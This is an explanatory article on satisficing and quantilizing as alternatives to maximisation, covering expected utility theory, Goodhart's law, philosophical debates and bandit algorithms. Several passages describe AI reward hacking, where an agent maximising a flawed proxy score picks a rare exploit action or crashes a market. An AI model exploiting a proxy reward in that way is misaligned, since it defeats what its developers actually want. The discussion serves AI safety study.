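# Satisficing and quantilizing: decision rules that accept a good enough action instead of the best one

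## Decision rules and what "good enough" can mean

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among the actions available to an agent. The most familiar rule is maximisation, which scores every action and takes the one with the highest score. Satisficing is an alternative that the economist Herbert Simon named in the 1950s by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer sets a threshold, called its aspiration level, and accepts any action that meets it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed quantilizing in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people would take. It keeps only the top-scoring fraction of that distribution and draws one action at random from it.

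Within AI safety, interest in satisficing and quantilizing comes from the worry that the score may be wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it crashes the market. If crashing the market makes the most money, a maximiser will do it. A satisficer or a quantilizer might not, but that depends a good deal on what "good enough" means, and people have used the phrase in at least four senses.

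### Actions, utilities and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard theory with a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker controls the action (take it or leave it) but not the weather, and the two together fix the outcome. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

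EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

Here Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 60%. Taking it has utility 5 in any weather, because the agent stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has utility 0 if the agent gets wet and 10 if the agent walks dry with free hands. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

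The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no maximiser's choice, but a satisficer's threshold has to change in the same way to keep its choices the same.

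The usual model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. At each step the agent observes its state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or a random mix of actions, in each situation. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. Expected total reward therefore has the same role as expected utility in a single choice, and one can treat a whole policy as a single action. A threshold can then apply to each step or to the policy's total. The two are not equivalent, since a policy may meet a threshold on its total and still fall short at several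 steps.

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, and has to find a good policy by trial and error.

### Proxy reward and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely write down everything they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is what developers want but cannot fully observe, from the proxy reward, which is the score used in training. For language models, the proxy may be a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, or an automatic check of a final answer. Both proxies lose information. For example, a checker that looks only at the answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs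 that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

A proxy can also fail just because it leaves out something we care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth supposes that we care about two goods, x and y (say, happiness and beauty), and that true utility is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That total of 4.25 is a loss if the agent started with 3 of each good but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, so maximising a proxy can still beat doing nothing.

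The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In the simplest, the proxy score equals the true value plus some error. The actions with the highest scores rank there partly because they are good and partly because the error favours them, so selecting hard on the score also selects hard for error. This happens with any inexact measure. The second mechanism often makes the problem worse, because extreme scores tend to occur in unusual circumstances where nobody has checked that the proxy tracks the goal. In the other two, the intervention itself breaks the causal link between the measure and the goal, or other agents game the measure.

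How much damage optimizing a proxy does depends on the proxy's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases. In the first, true value and error both follow bell curves, and true value varies more than the error. Raising the proxy then keeps raising the true value. If the two are independent and true value has three times the variance of the error, the paper's formula implies that true value makes up about three quarters of a very high score. In the second case, the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, and large errors tend to accompany low true values. The expected true value then falls towards the lowest possible level as the proxy rises. Optimizing a proxy is therefore not always harmful, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements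 of how common heavy tails are in practice.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Neth discusses a simple remedy that doesn't require knowing that point in advance: optimise the proxy, watch whether things are getting worse, and stop if they are. This works when harm arrives gradually and someone can notice it, but it doesn't prevent a single disastrous action that looks excellent until the agent takes it.

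### Four actions

Such an action can be very rare in ordinary behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which a model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks informative because it rises with acceptability across the two common outputs. But the rare third output scores highest, even though it is the least acceptable.

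The following case has the same structure and much higher stakes. An action's base probability is its probability under a trusted base distribution, for instance how often a person would take it. Its score is the expected utility the agent calculates for it.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| B | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| D | 0.1% | 100 | −1000 |

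The proxy is exactly right for A, B and C. D is an exploit, an action that triggers a fault in the scoring and does great harm. The fault is hard to find by testing, because someone who drew a thousand actions from the base distribution would miss D about 37% of the time.

A maximiser takes D because 100 is the highest score, and the result is −1000. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that maximising a proxy can lead to reward hacking if a bad output scores above the truly best one, as D does here with 100 against C's 8.

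A satisficer with a threshold of 6 may take B, C or D, and the rule doesn't specify which. If the agent examines actions in alphabetical order and stops at the first that passes, it takes B. If it picks among the three with equal probability, it takes D a third of the time and averages about −329. If it finds its candidates by searching for high scores, it may well take D every time. A higher threshold makes matters worse, since D is the only acceptable action for any threshold above 8 and up to 100.

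Satisficing protects an agent against errors at the very top of the scale but exposes it to errors in the middle, so it is not always safer than maximising. If D's faulty score were 7 instead of 100, the maximiser would choose C, the best option, while the satisficer with a threshold of 6 could still choose D.

### Four readings of a threshold

One way to decide whether an action is good enough is to compare its score with 6. Writers on the subject use three other tests, sometimes under the same name, and the umbrella example shows how most of them differ.

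Under an *expected level* rule, an action passes if its expected utility is at least α, or EU(a) ≥ α. With the original utilities and α = 4, taking the umbrella (5) and leaving it (4) both pass. In work on AI, "satisficer" usually means an agent that follows this rule, and MIRI describes satisficing in the same way. Rules designed to reach a target without exceeding it set a maximum on expected utility as well as a minimum.

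*Probability of reaching a level.* An action passes if the probability that its outcome reaches α is high enough. With α still at 4, taking the umbrella succeeds for certain and leaving it succeeds 40% of the time. Requiring a probability of at least 50% therefore rules out leaving it, even though leaving it reaches 4 on average. A satisficer uses this reading when its aspiration level applies to the actual outcome, as with a pension that has to be large enough to live on.

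This second kind of threshold becomes maximisation again rather easily. An agent that wants the highest possible chance of reaching α is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is 1 for outcomes at or above α and 0 for the rest. If α is 6, such an agent leaves the umbrella at home, because doing so gives it a 40% chance of reaching α and taking the umbrella gives it none. Gilbert and Weng cite operations research work from 1998 on optimising the probability that total reward passes a threshold.

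"Good enough" can mean that an action has a high enough *probability of being best* among those available. Taking the umbrella is best if it rains (60%) and leaving it is best otherwise (40%), so both pass at a bar of 30%. This test ignores how much utility an action yields and how bad a mistake would be. Leaving the umbrella would keep its 40% even if getting wet had a utility of −1000. The rule that accepts any action likely enough to be best uses this reading. In the example with four actions, the result depends on how unsure the agent is about its scores. If it trusts them completely, D is best with probability 1 and only D passes. If it allows a 20% chance that D's score is an error and D is in fact worse than the others, C has a 20% chance of being best, and both C and D pass at a bar of 10%.

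Under a rule based on *rank within a base distribution*, an action passes if it falls in the top fraction q of that distribution when actions are ranked by score. D fills the top 0.1%, C the next 9.9%, B the 40% below that, and A the bottom half, so the top tenth consists of C and D. Raising D's score from 100 to a million would not change its rank. Its base probability does matter, because if people took D one time in ten, D alone would fill the top tenth. Quantilizers use this reading. Best-of-N uses it more loosely, drawing a random sample of N candidates from a language model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

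Expected level and rank can pick out the same actions. Those that score at least 6 are also the top half of the base distribution, and in this sense MIRI can call quantilizing a formalisation of satisficing. A satisficer can then choose any of B, C and D, but a quantilizer has to draw from them in proportion to their base probabilities, so an action that people rarely take stays fairly rare for the agent.

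### Quantiles of actions and quantiles of outcomes

A quantile is a cut-off that separates a given fraction of a distribution from the rest, such as the median, which cuts it in half. "Quantilizing" is named after quantiles, and "quantized" in the same discussions means "based on quantiles". This is unrelated to quantization in engineering, which means rounding numbers to fewer digits, for example to reduce the memory a neural network needs.

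Quantile maximisation is easier to mistake for quantilizing. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives it a formal foundation. A quantile maximiser compares actions by one quantile of their possible outcomes, such as the median, and chooses the action for which it is highest. The lowest quantile is the worst case and the highest is the best case. The median outcome of leaving the umbrella is getting wet, with utility 0, so a median maximiser takes the umbrella. An agent that maximises the 70th percentile leaves it, because the outcome there has utility 10. Only the order of the outcomes matters, so the median maximiser still takes the umbrella under the second set of utilities, where the expected-utility maximiser switched to leaving it. Rostek also considers it an advantage that a few extreme outcomes cannot dominate the choice. Gilbert and Weng applied the idea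 to reinforcement learning with an algorithm that learns a policy for a chosen quantile, and tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*.

A quantile maximiser ranks each action by a quantile of its possible outcomes and takes the highest-ranked action, whereas a quantilizer ranks each action by its average outcome and applies the quantile to the actions. The two rules behave very differently on the four-action table. If the agent regards each score as certain, every quantile of an action's outcomes equals its score, so a quantile maximiser takes D whichever quantile it uses. Its resistance to extreme outcomes therefore doesn't protect it from errors in the scores.

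## The case for maximising expected utility

In the four-action example, a maximiser takes D and does great harm, but a defender of maximisation can blame the error in D's score. If D had its true score of −1000, the maximiser would take C, the best action, while a satisficer might settle for B. The main argument for maximising is more general. It starts from a few conditions on an agent's preferences that look hard to reject, and derives that the agent must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

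### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this argument its standard form. Maskin (2015), in *Normative vs. Positive Models*, dates the modern theory of choice from their work of 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield each possible outcome with a known probability. The theorem has four axioms:

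- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some gamble between L and N that it finds exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, and likewise for any other odds.

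If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

In the umbrella case, we can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, walking dry with free hands, and 0 to the worst, getting wet. By continuity, there is some probability *p* at which the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of carrying the umbrella is then *p*, which is one half under the original utilities (5, 0 and 10) and one third under the alternative ones (4, 2 and 8). Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40% chance of the best outcome, so a walker with the original utilities carries it and one with the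 alternative utilities leaves it, although both rank the three outcomes in the same order.

A utility function in this sense summarises preferences that the agent already has. The theorem doesn't specify what an agent should prefer, and an agent can satisfy its conditions without calculating anything. According to *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal character of their utilities (the significance of the gaps between the numbers) had any normative force. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should maximise its expected money or a score that somebody else wrote down.

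### Sure losses and dominated choices

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up paying for nothing. Suppose an agent violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. This series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, leaves the agent with A again but $3 poorer.

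Breaking independence can lead to a dominated choice, one that turns out worse than an available alternative whatever happens. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It starts with the toss between A and C, and pays $1 to replace A with B. If the coin then gives it B, it pays another $1 to swap B for A. It finishes with A and a loss of $2, or with C and a loss of $1. If it had refused both trades, it would have had A or C and lost nothing.

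These arguments require an agent that not only violates an axiom but also considers each trade by itself, without looking ahead. An agent that foresees the second trade can refuse the first, and one that can commit to a plan can make the first trade and decline the second. Someone, or some run of circumstances, must also offer the trades in the harmful order. So the arguments make a strong case against an agent that chooses one step at a time, and a weaker one against an agent that plans.

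Completeness is the axiom that philosophers doubt most readily. Someone may have no settled preference between two very different jobs, and still have none if the salary of the first falls slightly. She could then swap the first job for the second, and the second for the first at the lower salary, and end up worse off. But she can avoid this without ranking the two jobs, by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists goods that cannot be compared as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

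When the sums of money are certain, the most a satisficer can lose in such trades is the gap between what it has and its threshold. Suppose its threshold is $150,000, it holds a firm offer of $160,000, and someone proposes swapping that offer for one of $150,000. The rule allows it to accept and lose $10,000 for nothing, but doesn't allow it to go below $150,000, so further trades can't reduce its offer any more.

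A maximiser can also allow for doubts about its scores by including them in its probabilities. In the four-action example, suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to D's score being wrong and D actually being worth −1000. D's expected utility is then 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, which falls below C's 8 once *p* exceeds about 8.4%, so the maximiser takes C. If *p* is only 1%, D's expected utility is 89 and the maximiser still takes D. Including doubts therefore protects against a wrong score only if the agent has enough doubt about the right action. Designers who can't be sure of that may maximise their own expected utility by building an agent that follows a different rule.

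### Satisficing with the costs counted

Many apparent examples of satisficing look like maximising once we include the downsides of searching further. *Acting and satisficing* (Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a man who buys a good pair of shoes in the second shop he visits, although Toronto has dozens more and one of them probably has a nicer, cheaper pair. More shopping would mean missing coffee with a friend and dealing with more sales clerks. Tenenbaum calls such a person "a local satisficer, but a global maximizer", because settling for good enough shoes may give him the best afternoon overall.

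Selling a house is a case where we can calculate the threshold. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, imagines Hannah, who can't wait indefinitely for bids and decides to accept the first one above $200,000. To find out whether this is a good threshold, suppose further that bids arrive one at a time and are equally likely to fall anywhere between $150,000 and $250,000, that each bid she waits for costs her $2,000 in upkeep and interest, and that she can't return to a bid she has refused.

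If Hannah has a bid of $220,000, the next one has a 30% chance of beating it, by $15,000 on average. Waiting is worth $4,500 and costs $2,000, so she should wait. At $240,000 the chance is 10% and the average improvement $5,000, so waiting is worth only $500 and she should sell. The two sides balance at the reservation value *r*. In thousands of dollars:

(250 − r)² / 200 = 2, so r = 230

The left side is the chance that the next bid exceeds *r*, multiplied by the average excess when it does. Her situation is the same after every refusal, so the threshold never changes, and her best policy is to accept the first bid of at least $230,000.

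| Threshold | Chance that a bid passes | Average number of bids | Average price | Average after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% | 1 | $200,000 | $198,000 |
| $200,000 | 50% | 2 | $225,000 | $221,000 |
| $230,000 | 20% | 5 | $240,000 | $230,000 |
| $240,000 | 10% | 10 | $245,000 | $225,000 |

Hannah's original threshold of $200,000 loses her $9,000 on average. It would be the best threshold if each bid cost her $12,500. If she had a deadline, her threshold would fall as it approached, and she would have to accept the last bid if she had rejected all the others.

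Hannah's behaviour looks like a satisficer's, but her threshold depends on the cost of waiting and the bids she expects, which a satisficer's need not. Couto (2006), in a review of the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, makes a similar point about buying toothpaste. A true satisficer stops because the tube in her hand is good enough, and if her standards are high, she may search longer than a maximiser who values her time.

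When two bids arrive together, Hannah takes the higher one. Herbert Simon seems to have expected the same of a satisficing firm, since he wrote that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows.

One objection to counting the costs is that it gives too precise an answer. Intuitively, a seller makes no mistake either by taking a decent bid or by holding out for a bit more. Tenenbaum gives two replies on the maximiser's behalf. A busy person may do best to decide by a rough rule of thumb, which doesn't distinguish between nearly equal options. People's preferences may also be too imprecise to fix an exact trade-off between profit and convenience, though a maximiser who gives this reply has given up completeness.

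Extending the method to every case raises a more serious problem. Byron, in his introduction to *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), describes a general way to do it, which is to include whatever makes an option good enough, such as a car's price and reliability, in the buyer's utility. If we may do this after seeing the choice, we can describe any behaviour as maximising, and the claim that rational agents maximise has no content. The house example avoids this problem because we fix the costs and the range of bids first and derive the threshold from them. But it assumes that Hannah knows the range of bids and can do the calculation, and limits on knowledge and calculation were Simon's reasons for satisficing.

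### Targets as utility functions

An agent that wants the best chance of reaching a fixed target is also maximising expected utility. Its utility is 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is the probability of reaching the target.

Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi in 1996, and Robert Bordley and LiCalzi in 2000, extended the idea to targets that the agent doesn't know exactly. Suppose a woman thinks the annual income she will need in retirement is equally likely to be any amount from $20,000 to $40,000. An income of $24,000 then has a 20% chance of being enough, $30,000 has a 50% chance and $38,000 has a 90% chance. These probabilities serve as her utilities. A coin toss between $24,000 and $38,000 gives her a 55% chance of having enough, so she prefers it to a certain $30,000. If she knew she needed exactly $30,000, she would prefer the certain income, because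 the coin toss would give her enough only half the time.

In general, if the target is *T* and the outcome is *X*, then

P(X ≥ T) = E[F(X)]

where F(x) is the probability that the target is no higher than *x*. This requires the target to be independent of the outcome. If inflation raises both what the woman needs and what her investments pay, her utility has to depend on inflation as well as on income. The translation also works in reverse. We can rescale an increasing, bounded utility function to run from 0 to 1 and, given some technical conditions, read it as the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Talking about targets therefore doesn't by itself amount to rejecting expected utility.

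A fixed target can also make an agent reckless. If the woman needs exactly $30,000 and cares about nothing else, she will give up a certain $29,000 for a 1% chance of $30,000 and otherwise nothing. She is indifferent between all incomes above the target, so she loses nothing she values by taking a lower one. Someone who agrees that more would be better for her and still takes less is a harder case for defenders of maximising.

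### Taking less when more is free

The philosopher Michael Slote defended such choices. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), he describes someone at work in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The person would enjoy a snack and has no diet or dinner to worry about, but doesn't take one because things are fine as they are. Because a snack is so trivial, Slote adds a fairy-tale hero who uses his one wish to ask for enough money to live comfortably. The hero knows that more would make him better off, but sticks to his request when the wish-giver asks whether he is sure. Slote doesn't think the hero is irrational, or that he would be if he asked for more.

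Philip Pettit objected in 1984 that such a hero may well be maximising. If he is afraid of offending the wish-giver, or of what great wealth would do to his character, the modest wish is the best one for him overall. Slote agrees that some people have these motives but sees no reason to assume that everybody does. Pettit's point weakens the example, since readers may find the hero reasonable only because they assume he has such a motive, but it doesn't show that a hero without one would be irrational.

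Tenenbaum uses simpler cases where hidden motives are harder to find. If a buyer writes down two offers for a house, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, and everything else is equal, it seems plainly irrational for the seller to take the lower one. So does choosing worse ice cream over better at the same price. Yet if an option is rational because it is good enough, the lower offer should be as acceptable here as when it is the only offer. Satisficing looks sensible when something else is at stake, such as time or worry, but a maximiser can also take these into account.

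In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), Slote distinguishes instrumental satisficing, which serves some larger optimum, from intrinsic satisficing, which is rational in itself. He calls belief in the intrinsic kind the minority view and leaves the dispute to others. Tenenbaum cites the essay as a sign that Slote had changed his views. The essay appeared in Byron's collection, and Couto counts four contributors to that book who deny that intrinsic satisficing can be rational: Byron, Dreier, David Schmidtz and Jan Narveson.

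Byron asks what could make it rational to open a bottle of Shiraz if I prefer Zinfandel and that preference already takes account of every reason I have. According to Couto, Dreier goes further and concludes that nobody can fail to maximise expected utility, because in decision theory preferring an option means giving it higher utility.

Dreier's argument depends on what "prefer" means. If preference is whatever an agent's choices reveal, taking the lower offer just shows that the agent preferred it, and satisficing is impossible rather than irrational. If preference is a judgement about which option is better for the agent, she can choose against it, but the theorem doesn't settle whether doing so is irrational. Its axioms concern how preferences fit together, so we need a further premise that a rational agent always chooses what she judges better for herself. That premise is plausible,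 but Slote denies it.

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, gives the best later defence of Slote's conclusion, though he rejects most of the arguments for it. For Tucker, a satisficer aims at a good enough amount for its own sake and takes it knowing that a better option is open. This excludes people who take less because of a competing consideration, such as a promise or somebody's rights. The most common objection to satisficing is that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it, and that we may ignore that reason only if something else weighs against it. Tucker accepts the first premise but denies the second. He distinguishes reasons that require a choice from reasons that merely justify it. Someone choosing between lives with 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being has a reason that justifies taking the extra unit, but may not be required to take it.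 In his view, improvements are required only up to the level at which life goes well.

This view is consistent, and critics can't refute it just by repeating their second premise. But Tucker acknowledges that he has no positive argument for it and calls the result a kind of stalemate. The intuition about the two house offers still supports maximising, and a defender of satisficing has to explain it away.

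The case for maximising is weaker when there is no best option. If a genie will grant any finite level of well-being, every request is worse than some other, and many philosophers accept that we may settle for some very high level. Tenenbaum argues that maximising is also impossible for some vague ends in ordinary life, so a rational agent needs a satisficing rule. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon has no exact date or finishing time in mind and pursues the goal through many small actions over months. Neither case shows that we may turn down a best option when there is one.

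### Satisficing in ethics

Slote also proposed a moral version of satisficing. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes and usually requires the act with the best outcome, but satisficing consequentialism requires only a good enough outcome. This makes morality less demanding and leaves room for supererogation, which is doing more good than duty requires. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka distinguishes two thresholds. An absolute threshold requires nothing more once things are good enough, while a comparative threshold always requires a reasonable share of the best possible improvement.

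Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that an absolute threshold permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose an outcome worth 10 is good enough, and one worth 50 will happen if I do nothing. The rule allows me to step in and reduce the 50 to 10. Yetter Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, accepts the objection and changes the theory so that an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. He measures an act's burden by the willpower it takes. Stepping in is then wrong, because doing nothing does more good and takes no more willpower. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes instead that the ratio of good done to burden borne should be high enough.

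Both proposals let us do less than the best only because the best would require us to make sacrifices mostly for other people's benefit. That reason doesn't apply when Hannah compares two offers for her own house, since her utility already includes her own sacrifices. Dreier also defends satisficing in ethics but rejects it for rational choice. Couto reports that he thinks ethics has two standpoints, the saint's and the dutiful person's, whereas rationality has only one, which is responding to whatever reasons we have. By contrast, Mark van Roojen argues in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* that satisficing can be rational without maximising anything, provided that some reasons for action are not reasons to promote value. A right not to be tortured might be such a reason, but Hannah has no reason of that kind to take the lower offer.

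## The case for stopping at good enough

Hannah can work out that she should hold out for $230,000 only because she knows what bids to expect and what it costs her to wait for another. Herbert Simon based his case for satisficing on the observation that people seldom know such things. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) points out that the standard theory requires a person to foresee every outcome, attach a definite payoff to each, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know which outcome an action will produce or at least how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He wanted to describe a kind of rationality that suits the information and computing capacity people actually have, and he called it "approximate". Competition Policy International dates the better-known term "bounded rationality" to 1957.

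### Sorting outcomes into two classes

Simon's first simplification is to give outcomes only two values, 1 if they are satisfactory and 0 if they are not. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The seller then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This rule needs no probabilities because the action must be certain to meet the threshold, but there may be no such action, or there may be several.

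Simon thought that chess players choose moves in much this way. He estimated that, from the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each side can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Instead of examining them all, a player can look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils it. Simon tried this on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The method works only in games where a good share of the winning positions are easy to recognise as winning.

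Thresholds also help when an agent can't put everything it values on one scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The agent therefore doesn't need complete preferences, which are required by an axiom in the case for maximising.

Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller may never have both to choose from. He added that classing offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a close enough approximation if extra money matters little above the threshold. Neither reply justifies taking $16,000 when both offers are available, so Simon's argument doesn't support Slote's view that taking less can be rational in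 itself.

### Aspiration levels that move

People often examine their options in sequence, and Simon's satisficer takes the first satisfactory one it finds. Its aspiration level may rise during the search if satisfactory options are easy to find, or fall until one passes if they are hard to find. A more persistent agent keeps its level and looks for new options instead of lowering it. Simon gave students and friends a problem that included a gamble between a very large profit and ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. Many tried to invent a safer alternative that the problem didn't allow.

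A maximiser would reply that there is a best amount of persistence, which depends on how much time and money further search takes and what it is likely to find. Simon agreed that we could calculate it if we knew those quantities, and he derived the best price to hold out for in a house sale like Hannah's. But to calculate that price, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers on all later days. A seller without that information can use what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality", starting with a high price, watching what people offer, and adjusting.

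This is his answer to the claim that satisficing is just maximising with the search costs counted. *Embodied Heuristics* likewise argues that economists who redefined bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints changed what Simon meant. But Simon conceded to the maximiser that we usually need a broader standard covering both procedures to judge whether one is more rational than the other. A theorist may therefore use expected utility to show that a simple rule works well, even though the person following the rule calculates nothing.

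In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon considered how the environment can make simple rules sufficient. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) describes his example, an organism that only needs to eat. It can store only a limited amount of energy, so it explores until it finds food, eats, and rests once it has enough. Suppose one place in a hundred has food and the organism can take 100 steps before it starves. If it sees one new place at each step, it has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If it sees five, the chance is 0.7%. If one place in ten has food, it will almost certainly survive even if it sees only one place per step. *4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer version of the model, also shows that vision matters where food is fairly rare. The best possible route would gain the organism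 little, since it can't store much more than it needs.

Lejarraga and Hertwig also analysed how 198 people chose between a safe and a risky option 100 times in a row. About 63% switched options more often when the choices involved losses than when they involved gains, and 35% did the reverse. The rule that best matched this pattern was to repeat a choice after a relatively good outcome and switch more readily after a worse one. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that this rule resembles satisficing with an aspiration level that resets after every outcome, but they call the link speculative. A wish to avoid the worst outcome could also explain why people explore more when they face losses.

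### Three algorithms for repeated choice

Computer scientists call this kind of task a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. It has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the one that looks best). Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give examples where people want a good enough option rather than the best. A cloud service operator may need 99% of requests to finish on time, and a retailer may aim to keep products in stock 90% to 95% of the time.

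Suppose there are three options, X, Y and Z, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and otherwise give 0. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, and its aspiration level α is 0.6.

The simplest algorithm is *policy satisficing*, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) define in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*. Before each choice, the agent calculates the average payoff of each option so far. If any average is above α, it takes the option with the highest average, and otherwise it picks an option at random. If the agent tries Z first and gets a payoff of 1, it will stay with Z until Z's average drops below 0.6, and then explore again. Its exploration is wasteful, though, because it is as likely to try an option that has failed fifty times as one that has failed once.

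*Risk-sensitive satisficing* (RS) uses the number of tries as well as the average. The agent always takes the option with the highest value of

RSᵢ = nᵢ(Eᵢ − α)

where nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen option *i* and Eᵢ is that option's average payoff so far. We can think of RSᵢ as the balance of an account. Each time the agent tries the option, it adds the payoff and subtracts α.

Suppose one option has succeeded 8 times in 20 tries and another 3 times in 5, so their success rates are 0.4 and 0.6. If α is 0.7, neither is good enough. Their balances are −6 and −0.5, and the agent takes the second, which it has tried less and which may be better than it looks. If α is 0.3, both are good enough, with balances of 2 and 1.5, and the agent takes the first because its longer record is less likely to be luck. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026)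 compares this with the behavior of animals that tend to prefer variable food sources when short of food and reliable ones otherwise.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that RS eventually chooses only acceptable options, provided that at least one option's true average exceeds α. If the agent kept choosing an option below α, that option's balance would fall without limit and eventually drop below an acceptable option's. So the agent must choose some acceptable option repeatedly, and that option's balance grows without limit. Once this balance stays positive, options with falling balances can't overtake it. But the agent may not end up with the best option. With α at 0.6, it can settle on Y and never return to X.

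*SAT-UCB*, which Michel and colleagues proposed in 2023, explores more systematically. As Shinriki and colleagues describe it, the agent chooses among the options whose averages have reached α. If there are none, it uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds a margin to each average and takes the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the agent tries an option more often. For example, the method would choose an option that averages 0.50 with a margin of 0.30 over one that averages 0.55 with a margin of 0.10.

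A variant called SAT-UCB+ chooses differently among the options that pass. It both adds the margin to the average and subtracts it to get a range of plausible values, then picks the option with the largest share of its range above α. If α is 0.6, an option that averages 0.8 with a margin of 0.4 has 75% of its range above the threshold. SAT-UCB+ would pick an option that averages 0.7 with a margin of 0.1 over that one, because its whole range is above the threshold. The variant has no proven guarantee.

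### Two kinds of regret

Ordinary regret compares each choice with the best option, while satisficing regret compares it with the aspiration level. If μ(aₜ) is the true average payoff of the option chosen at step *t*, and μ* is that of the best option, then over T steps

Regret = E[ Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)) ]

Satisficing regret = E[ Σₜ max(α − μ(aₜ), 0) ]

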